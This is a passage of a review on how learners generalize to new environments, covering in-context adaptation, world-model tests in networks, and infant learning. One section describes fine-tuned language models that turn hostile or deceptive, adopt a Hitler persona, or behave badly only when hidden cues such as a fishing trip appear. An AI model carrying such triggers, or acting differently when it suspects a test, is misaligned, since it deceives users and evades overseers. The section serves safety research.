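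Context clearly helped the model recognize handwriting. Without earlier images, it did about as well as a model trained in the ordinary way. With 25 images from the same writer, it reached 87.2% accuracy, and more images added little. Its lowest accuracy on any of the 35 new writers rose from 59.8% to 70.6%. One person's 1 can look like another person's 7, so other samples from the same writer plausibly help the model identify ambiguous characters. The model trained on mixed sequences gained only about 3 percentage points from context. Context also helped with rotated digits, but less, and this was a weaker test of new environments because the training data included all the angles.

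Knowledge of the environment can't explain the large gains on tissue samples and distorted photographs, because they appeared before the model had received any earlier images and were just as large after training on mixed sequences. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the network learned better features because it was trained with other images in context. The network's design alone was not enough, since the same design trained without context scored only 50.1% on the tissue samples, which is about chance. The baseline may also have been weak. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) compared other methods on the same tissue collection and found that they all performed similarly when properly tuned.

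### How new the environment can be

Unlabelled inputs can show that an environment has changed without showing what the change means. Suppose an instrument's readings average 0 for healthy patients and 4 for ill patients in a training hospital. In a new hospital, the instrument adds 10 to every reading, so the readings cluster around 10 and 14. A learner can reasonably guess that the higher cluster contains the ill patients, because this makes the new hospital more like the old one than the opposite guess would.

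If a third hospital's instrument reversed the scale, with ill patients around 0 and healthy ones around 4, the clusters would look exactly like those in the training hospital. The learner would then misdiagnose nearly everyone, however many readings it received.

Gupta and colleagues prove a version of this idea for data that follow a bell curve within each class. They describe each environment by the frequency, average and spread of its two classes, and add an imaginary copy of each training environment with the classes swapped. An in-context method can make the best possible predictions in any new environment that is closer to a real training environment than to any of the swapped copies. The new environment can be far from all the training ones, as the second hospital shows. The theorem proves that such a method exists, but not that training a network will produce it.

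### Using a stable feature to interpret an unstable one

A stable feature could expose the backwards instrument. If ill patients also tend to have a fever in every hospital, the readings of feverish patients show which cluster is which, even if fever is an unreliable sign. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* develops this idea into *Stable Feature Boosting*. The method first uses the training environments to learn a stable predictor, for example with invariant risk minimisation, and a separate set of unstable features. In the new environment, it then works without labels:

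1. Let the stable predictor guess a label for each example.
2. Train a second classifier to predict these guesses from the unstable features alone.
3. Correct the second classifier for the errors in the guesses.
4. Combine the two classifiers.

The correction for a yes-or-no label is

P(Y = 1 | U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where Y is the true label, U the unstable feature and Ŷ the guess. ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of correct guesses among examples whose true label is 0 and 1. The method can estimate them without labels because a well-calibrated predictor's confidence shows how often it is right.

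In the test environment of Coloured MNIST, only 10% of red images have the label 1. The method doesn't know this, but it can see that the digit's shape suggests 1 in 30% of the red images. Shape is right 75% of the time for both labels, so the corrected figure is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10. The method has found that colour now points the other way. (In practice it uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses, which gives the same result here.)

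The method combines the classifiers by multiplying their odds and dividing by the label's overall odds, which are even here. For a red image with a high digit, the shape classifier gives odds of 3 to 1 that the label is 1, and the colour classifier gives odds of 1 to 9. The product is 1 to 3, or a 25% chance that the label is 1, so the method predicts 0.

Over ten runs, ordinary training averaged 27.9% accuracy in the test environment and invariant risk minimisation averaged 69.7%. Stable Feature Boosting scored 70.6% before adapting and 88.1% afterwards, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled images from the test environment.

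The proof behind the method requires that the stable feature is stable, that it predicts the label at least slightly better than chance in the new environment, and that predictions based on it are well calibrated. A weakly predictive stable feature is enough in principle but requires more unlabelled data. The method could not start on the XOR problem if one of the two inputs were the stable feature, because neither input predicts the label by itself.

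The proof also assumes that stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known. Coloured MNIST meets this condition because the colour depends only on the label. Photographs may violate it. If tall grass hides the legs of cows, for example, a shape detector will make more mistakes on grass, and the method will wrongly estimate how grass relates to the label. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since the method scored 88.6% on artificial data that violated it, compared with 69.6% for invariant risk minimisation. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adapting added 2 to 3 points.

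### When context has nothing to add

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, prove that other inputs from the same environment can improve a prediction only if two conditions hold:

- The other inputs reveal something about the environment that the current input does not.
- The environment reveals something about the label that the current input does not.

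A classifier for brain scans from different makes of scanner does not always benefit from context, such as further scans from the same machine. If the edge of every scan shows which make produced it, a network can already adjust for the make, and the further scans add nothing. Context also adds nothing if the scanners differ only in which patients they receive, while the relation between scan and disease stays the same, which statisticians call *covariate shift*.

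Researchers can check both conditions in advance by training simple models to predict the environment and the label, with and without the extra information. On PACS, one picture was enough to tell a painting from a photograph, so the first condition failed. On OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, one picture was not enough to identify the environment, but knowing the environment didn't help to recognise the object. As predicted, context didn't improve results on either collection. Stable Feature Boosting may have made its small gain on PACS because it trains a new classifier in the new environment, whereas a model given a context summary can only use it in the way it learned during training.

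A system can still use context to detect an unfamiliar environment. Müller and colleagues measured how far the summary of a set of inputs was from the nearest summaries in training. They used the ordinary predictor when the distance was small and an invariant one, which they assumed was available, when it was large. On Coloured MNIST, this gave 84.1% accuracy in familiar environments and 73.1% in the reversed one. When they judged familiarity from single images, accuracy in the reversed environment fell to 14.0%, because a single red digit looks much like those seen in training.

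Switching is more cautious than Stable Feature Boosting. It gives up the information in the colour but doesn't have to work out what the colour now means. Both methods combine the two schools, because both need an invariant predictor, which switching uses as a fallback and Stable Feature Boosting uses as a teacher.

A model that detects a new environment may still predict poorly in it. Müller and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from the weather, using data from every season except winter. Its context summaries distinguished winter days from the rest perfectly. Yet its squared error rose from 2.09 to 5.7 in winter, which was only slightly better than the 6.08 of a model without context.

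### Instructions that account for unwanted behaviour

With language models, developers can write the context themselves. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which often teach it more than the developer wants. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples and removes the instruction after training. The behaviour then appears less often than if the model had been trained without the instruction.

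In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Because the two habits always occurred together, nothing in the data indicated which one the model should keep, as when each kind of bird in a set of photographs always appears against the same background. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, it answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

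The method also works against a planted spurious correlation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 in the training data and the others 0 to 2, but the test data reversed this correlation. With the best of six wordings, stating the correlation in the training instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

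The same technique has been applied to a more serious problem, *emergent misalignment*. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user sometimes also become hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues found that including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this effect. It also worked for two other datasets that cause the same problem, one of which contains only odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow habit in the training data, such as writing insecure code.

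### Why removing the instruction removes the behaviour

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The arithmetic resembles gradient starvation, although here the effect is deliberate. If a model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.001, an example in Spanish pulls it towards Spanish with a strength of about 0.999. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.99, the strength falls to 0.01.

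In support of this account, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually suppressed it better after training. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other experiments. This pattern did not hold for a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to draw out harmful behaviour, possibly because the models refuse.

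A rival explanation is that the presence of an instruction matters more than its content. A model may tie everything it learns to whatever text accompanies the training examples, and show less of it when that text is missing. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to this. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as not to write in the programming language C#, worked much worse. Tan and colleagues likewise found that a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour gave no protection. But one of their results fits the rival explanation, because in GPT-4.1 the instruction about Spanish also weakened learning to write in capitals.

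The method is also fragile. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Longer training seemed to weaken the protection. Two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request.

### When context becomes another shortcut

Inoculation often hides a behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model output "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never output that name when tested without the instruction, but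 did so nearly every time when it was restored.

Other instructions brought the persona back too. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the models claimed to be Hitler 0% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring it back. When the training instruction was instead about well-known people of the 20th century, the persona returned only if a later instruction had very similar wording.

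Models can learn such triggers from ordinary mixtures of good and bad data, without any inoculation. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers with and without a cue from training. The last row comes from Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, and the others from Dubiński and colleagues:

| Training | Cue in the test | Without cue | With cue |
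|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Ordinary conversations with 20% insecure code | Request to answer in the form of program code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching purposes | Statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Harmful advice, with inoculation | The training instruction | 1.2% | 48.1% |

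The result in the last row is the least surprising, since the instruction is to be malicious. The fishing trip result is more worrying because the trip has nothing to do with poison. A safety test that never mentioned the sea would have missed the problem with that model.

A prompt's wording is an imperfect guide to whether it will act as a trigger. Kwon and colleagues compared the network's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the inoculated training examples. The more similar the two states, the more misaligned answers the prompt produced, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 in two models. Similarity of wording was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. These correlations don't show that the internal state causes the behaviour.

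Later variants have reduced the problem without solving it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had written itself. The original instruction then produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers, and harmless prompts no longer triggered any. Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker word instead of a description, but a prompt that negated the instruction often still triggered the behaviour. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, although the method gives only partial protection when models learn by trial and error to exploit flaws in their scoring.

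These failures and the successes with handwriting both come from models that tie their behaviour to context. Other characters by the same writer help because one person wrote them all, which is also true of new writers. The inoculation instruction accompanied every bad example, so its topic, sentence form and individual words predicted the behaviour equally well. Nothing in training favoured the instruction's meaning over the word "roleplaying". Infants and animals can also tie what they learn to incidental features of a place, and AI agents have relied on such cues and misjudged whether they were in a test.

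As with birds and backgrounds, the natural remedy is to add exceptions, which here are similar instructions followed by good behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) partly does this by adding clean examples to the training data, aiming to narrow the range of prompts that act as triggers.

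## Tests for world models inside trained networks

The theorems on general agents show what a sufficiently capable agent must have learned, but not whether a particular network has learned it. To find out, researchers edit a network's internal activity and see what changes, check whether all its outputs are consistent with one possible world, or train it on a few examples of something new and see how it generalizes. These tests sometimes give conflicting results for the same network because each has a different criterion for success.

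### A board inside the network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, with no information about the board or the discs changing colour.

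After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any of the games that open on one particular square (a quarter of all possible games), predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to classify each square of the board as empty, black or white. At the network's best layer, a two-layer probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with at least 25.4% when the same kind of probe was applied to an untrained network. Success on this test means that the activity contains a state representation.

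A simpler, linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, was wrong about at least 20.4% of the squares. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found a closely related representation that is linear. It records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Reading a disc's colour from this is an XOR problem, because the colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A linear probe that recognised empty squares but guessed the colours would be wrong on half of the squares that hold a disc. Discs cover 47% of squares, so its error rate would be about 23%, close to what Li and colleagues measured.

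### Does the probe supply the board itself?

The moves so far determine the board, so a powerful probe could work out the board from any activity that preserves the moves, even if the network never did so. Comparing with an untrained network is only a partial control, because a trained network might keep a clearer record of the moves without working out the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) raises the related objection that a probe can often read many different things from the same activity but can't show which of them the network uses.

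Interventions can largely settle whether the network uses the board that the probe reads. Li and colleagues adjusted the activity in the middle of a computation until the probe read one square differently, such as black instead of white. If the network used the board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. In 1,000 test positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors (missing legal moves plus illegal ones) from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000, where the edit created a board that no legal game can produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is better evidence because the network can't have stored the right moves for impossible boards, so it must apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board it represents.

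The edit had to be repeated in successive layers because later layers partly restored the original disc. The experiment shows that the network uses its representation of the board to find legal moves, but it did not test any other use.

### Do the outputs fit one city?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested networks using only their outputs. They trained three networks on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example listed the origin, the destination and every turn, such as "north" or "south-west". One network trained on shortest routes, another on slightly varied shortest routes, and the third on random walks. The first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, and nearly every turn the three networks predicted was legal.

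However, legal moves are weak evidence that a network has a world model, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of the game Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The same moves can be legal on two different boards for a long time before the difference between the boards affects which moves are legal.

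They therefore compare longer continuations. *Compression* takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after both, where "allow" means giving every turn a probability above 1%. *Distinction* takes routes that lead to different situations and measures whether the network finds the continuations that are legal in one but not the other. On both, 1 is a perfect score. In a further test, random legal turns replaced some of the network's own:

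| Training routes | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Compression | Distinction (share found) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Replacing 1% of the turns lowered the first network's success rate to 69%. Its training data contained only shortest routes, with no examples of drivers who had strayed from them, so any detour put the network in a situation it hadn't been trained on. The third network probably did much better because it was trained on random walks, which go everywhere.

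Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network, adding a false street only when the network's turns required one. Some streets on this map ran east but were labelled "north-west", and others would need flyovers. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map of the city was incoherent.

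The same tests distinguished two Othello networks that had produced similar probe results. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to treat different openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. Language models of the time also scored poorly on these tests when given puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. The other seven models' compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

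### A good map and a lost driver

Errors that aren't random can have causes other than a bad map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found a very accurate map. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

They also showed that the network uses this map. For taxis one move from their destination, they changed the encoded position to another intersection that was also one move away, but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the right move for the new position. It never chose that move without an edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead. In another test, they inserted an intersection, supplied a move and measured which intersection's signal grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the intersection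 the move leads to. This is evidence of a world model in the stricter sense, because the network computes where a move leads.

The incoherent routes arose because the network sometimes misidentified its position. It represents 4,516 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their signals overlap, which is called *superposition*. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make a wrong intersection's signal stronger, and the network then picks a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. This happened most often on long trips that were still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of situations in training but 5.4% in the mapping test.

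The compression test had also penalised the network for errors it made on difficult continuations after locating the routes correctly. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network placed both routes at the correct shared intersection.

Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on detours from 63% to 72%. Both results are still well short of perfect, so either the repair was crude or losing track of its position is not the network's only problem. The network still fails the 2024 standard of consistent behaviour, whether its map is wrong or it gets lost on a correct one, but the difference matters a great deal to an engineer trying to fix it.

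The 2024 conclusion holds up better for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on varied shortest routes. The network that was best at finding short routes was among those with the fewest reliably identifiable intersections.

### Learning something new from a few examples

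A learner's *inductive bias* is how it tends to answer questions that its data leave open. Vafa and colleagues argued in 2025 that a network with a world model should answer such questions in ways that fit the structure of that world. Despite its name, their *inductive bias probe* does not use the network's internal activity.

One example is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1. The network has trained on lists of moves (left, right or stay). "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The test then runs as follows:

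1. Toss a coin for each position to label it 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the position where it ends.
3. Record the labels that the network gives to other lists.
4. Start again from the original network with new coin tosses, for 100 rounds in all.

Two scores summarise the results:

respect = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguish = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

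Here x and x′ are two lists of moves, φ gives the true position at the end of a list, and m_D is the network after fine-tuning on the labelled examples D. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. A network that gave every list the same label would have a perfect respect score but would not distinguish any positions from each other.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always predicted legal moves but scored 0.48 on respect and 0.68 on distinguishing. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, learning to predict moves improved neither of the transformer's scores. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84.

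The Othello networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced an incorrect board that had the correct set of legal moves.

These results are consistent with the editing experiments. A network can represent the board and use it to find legal moves, yet rely on something coarser when it learns a new task from 100 examples. Fine-tuning also changes the network's weights, so the scores measure both whether the network represents the board and how easily it can use that representation to learn something new.

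Vafa and colleagues also claim that the scores predict performance on new tasks. They took five types of network, each with and without training on Othello moves, and taught them three tasks that depend on the board, such as telling which colour has more discs. They combined the two scores as respect/(1 − distinguish) and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance, but don't say whether they are positive or negative. When calculated from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy are negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so networks with better combined scores tended to be less accurate. One untrained network has a ratio of 22.8, compared with 1.4 to 4.5 for the others, but the correlations are also negative among the five trained networks alone.

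The published figures therefore don't support the claimed link. However, every trained network beat its untrained counterpart on all three tasks. The transformer's accuracy at telling which colour has more discs rose from 75.4% to 95.6% with training, so it had learned something useful about the board by predicting moves.

### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of force, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

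They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. For one sample of solar systems the best formula was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. When the same search was run on the answers of a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law each time.

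The comparison is not entirely fair, because the simple predictor was given the planet's mass, on which the force depends, and the network was not. The network could hardly infer the mass from the orbit, since a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network two true force values from every test orbit, so that it had to infer only the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it too produced a wrong law, in which force falls off exponentially with distance.

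In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were adjacent. It never learned this accurately, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

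Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise during training. What their networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | Fit of a linear probe for the force (R²) | Fit of a linear probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it computes something close to Newton's force. This makes sense because the next position after a short interval Δt is approximately 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a·Δt², where r_t is the current position and a is the acceleration. The first two terms come directly from the input, so the network only has to compute the acceleration. The ellipse-fitting networks made better long-range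 predictions because a long history averages out noise.

This evidence comes from probes alone, without editing, so the usual objection to probes applies. Liu and colleagues also used an easier problem, in which the sun's mass never varies. Even so, their results suggest that the earlier network had probably learned a different regularity from the one its testers were looking for.

In a small extra test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and ten force values, without saying that they were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, but they didn't apply it. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about newer models.

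### Physics in generated video

Similarly, a video generator may produce a convincing clip by using physical laws it has learned or by drawing on similar clips in its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, controlled the training data completely by training generators on simulated videos of simple shapes that move, fall and collide. They then supplied the first few frames of a new video and let the generator continue it.

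In familiar conditions, more data and larger networks helped. For a ball moving at constant speed, the error in speed fell from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the 0.010 that comes from measuring the true videos. Outside the range of training speeds, scale didn't help. Kang and colleagues then tested what the generators did instead:

- Generators that had seen only slow and fast balls tended to push balls of medium speed away from their starting speed. The error shrank when the gap between the training speeds was smaller.
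- A generator trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball suddenly reverse, apparently because a video of a ball moving the other way was the closest match.
- After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square.

The last result resembles the confusion of birds with backgrounds, because colour and shape always went together in training. But every training video also showed objects keeping their shape, and the generator changed an object's shape to produce a familiar combination. From several tests in which attributes conflicted like this, Kang and colleagues conclude that generators match training cases by colour first, then size, speed and shape.

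Training on more combinations of objects did reduce errors on new combinations. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object. People judged 67% of the model's videos of new combinations physically abnormal after it had trained on 6 combinations, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. For combinations seen in training, the figure stayed at 2 to 3%.

Tests of commercial video generators are more realistic but less conclusive, because outsiders don't know what the generators were trained on. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which scores videos by asking detailed questions about them, gives Sora 2 a score of 0.95 for showing the right objects but only 0.69 for physics, and gives Veo 3 scores of 0.98 and 0.68. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that video models do worse when one physical law sets the starting conditions for another, as when an object falls and then hits something,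 and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. In *Principia* (2026), generators still produced implausible falls, collisions and springs, though one correctly showed a solid cylinder rolling faster than a hollow one. Larger versions of Gemini and Qwen, which interpret images and video, did no better than smaller ones on the tests in *Principia*.

Written prompts also complicate testing. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt described the fall.

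### Rules of thumb and world models

Vafa and colleagues contrast world models with rules of thumb that work for one task and fail elsewhere, and cite an earlier analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" in an Othello network. The taxi network suggests that a network can have both. Its signals are similar for intersections with the same legal turns, much as Othello networks confuse boards with the same legal moves, but it still distinguishes nearly all of its intersections. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this grouping makes the map safer to use. If the network mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover its position afterwards.

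Networks may also learn rules of thumb as a step toward a world model. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training and found that it learned legal turns and the rough direction of the destination before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. The networks trained on shortest routes also had a usable sense of direction but a poor map. Perhaps they didn't need a better one, since a driver who never leaves the shortest route can navigate without knowing most of the city.

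Zhu notes that a model doesn't have to reproduce every detail, only what matters for its purpose. World models can therefore differ in how much of the world they cover, how precise they are, and how reliably the network uses them. A network can do well in one respect and badly in another, so no single score can establish whether it has a world model. The difference between copying cases and combining rules may also be gradual, as the fall in abnormal videos from 67% to 10% suggests.

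Which of two good models is better also depends on their purpose. An ellipse fitted to a hundred past positions predicts the path of an undisturbed planet very well. But if a passing star knocked the planet into a new orbit, most of those positions would mislead the network, whereas a rule based on force would need only two new positions. Liu and colleagues expect the force rule to cope better with such unfamiliar situations, but they haven't tested this.

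## Studies of variation and context in infants, adults and animals

Psychologists test people and animals much as researchers tested networks with birds and backgrounds, by changing which features appear together. But a baby or a rat can't report what it has learned, so researchers infer it from glances, kicks and other behaviour.

### Links across a changing word

In English, "is" predicts "-ing" in phrases such as "is singing" and "is thinking", whatever verb comes between them. A learner who tracks only neighbouring words would miss this stable link.

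Gómez (2002), in *Variability and Detection of Invariant Structure*, tested when people notice links between words that are not adjacent. She played adults three-word sentences in an invented language, such as "pel wadim rud". The first word always determined the third, so "pel" went with "rud", "vot" with "jic" and "dak" with "tood". The middle word came from a set of 2, 6, 12 or 24 words, depending on the group. Afterwards the adults had to tell correct sentences from ones with the wrong ending, such as "pel wadim jic". Both "pel wadim" and "wadim jic" had occurred in training, so the adults could detect the error only if they had learned the link between the first and third words.

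Adults learned the links between the words on either side of the middle word only when the middle word varied most. Eighteen-month-olds heard a simpler language with two pairs instead of three. They too learned the links with 24 middle words but not with 12, according to Grama and Wijnen (2018) in *Learning and generalizing non-adjacent dependencies in 18-month-olds*.

The link itself was equally reliable in every group. What changed was how well the first word predicted its neighbour. The table shows this for a later version of the experiment, in which every adult heard 432 sentences and each pair occurred 144 times:

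| Middle words | Chance of predicting the middle word from the first | Chance of predicting the third word from the first | Times each sentence occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 144 |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 72 |
| 6 | 17% | 100% | 24 |
| 12 | 8% | 100% | 12 |
| 24 | 4% | 100% | 6 |

When there are few middle words, learners seem to focus on neighbouring words, according to the review *Non‐adjacent Dependency Learning in Humans and Other Animals*. With 24 middle words, neighbouring words are almost no help in predicting each other, and the one dependable link, between the words on either side of the middle word, stands out.

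Adults did better with 72 different sentences than with six that they heard far more often. In principle, two middle words should have been enough, just as two environments were enough for Coloured MNIST. Someone who memorised the six possible sentences could also have passed the test.

### How solid is the effect?

*Reduction of Uncertainty in Human Sequential Learning* (Onnis, Christiansen and colleagues, including Gómez, 2003) reports the later version, with 12 adults in each group. Accuracy rose only gradually between 2 and 24 middle words and did not differ reliably between 12 and 24. When the adults read the sentences instead of hearing them, the number of middle words made no significant difference.

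Onnis and colleagues also added a group with a single middle word, and its accuracy was close to 100%. They suggest that people look for a contrast between what changes and what stays the same. With one middle word, only the outer words change, so they attract attention. A simpler explanation is that three sentences are easy to memorise. Onnis and colleagues reply that six sentences should be easy too. But six sentences that share their middle words may be easier to mix up, and the researchers had begun a control experiment to check this.

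Hsu, Tomblin and Christiansen (2014), in *Impaired statistical learning of non-adjacent dependencies in adolescents with specific language impairment*, used larger groups of 20. Adolescents with typical language accepted correct sentences more often than wrong ones, by 16 percentage points with a set of 2 middle words, 13 points with 12 words and 30 points with 24 words. This resembles the original result, but the differences between set sizes were not statistically significant. Adolescents with a language impairment showed no significant learning at any set size, so variation doesn't help everyone.

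Variation may work by directing attention. In *An attention based associative account of adjacent and nonadjacent dependency learning*, Pacton and Perruchet gave adults sequences of digits that contained both adjacent and nonadjacent links, and a task that made them attend to one kind. The adults mostly learned that kind. On this view, a learner could pick up the link between "pel" and "rud" without much variation if something else drew attention to the two words together.

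A harder test is whether learners still recognise a pair of linked words when the word between them is new to them. Children need this ability to use "is" and "-ing" with a new verb. Sturm (2011), in *Domain-specificity in the Acquisition of Non-adjacent Dependencies*, objects that Gómez used only familiar middle words. Grama and Wijnen therefore played Dutch 18-month-olds two minutes of sentences with 24 middle words, then tested them with three new ones. The infants showed no sign of recognising the pairs, although adults had recognised them in an earlier experiment. Perhaps the infants had learned that 24 particular words could come between "tep" and "lut", but not that any word could.

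Age affects whether infants learn links between nonadjacent words, even when the words are familiar. Gómez and Maye (2005), in *The Developmental Trajectory of Nonadjacent Dependency Learning*, found no such learning at 12 months and the beginnings of it at 15 months.

### Correlations that older infants ignore

Infants also become more selective about which correlations they learn. In 1995 Kelly Madole and Leslie Cohen showed infants objects whose parts had a distinctive look and a function. In one condition, the look of a part predicted what that part did, so the look of the wheels might predict whether they rolled. In the other, it predicted what a different part did, such as whether the top spun.

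*Development of adaptive constraints in infants' perception of form-function correlations* reports that 14-month-olds learned both kinds of correlation, while 18-month-olds learned only the kind within a single part. Choi and Rakison, in *First Contact*, describe this as a shift from learning correlations indiscriminately to attending only to those that fit the real world.

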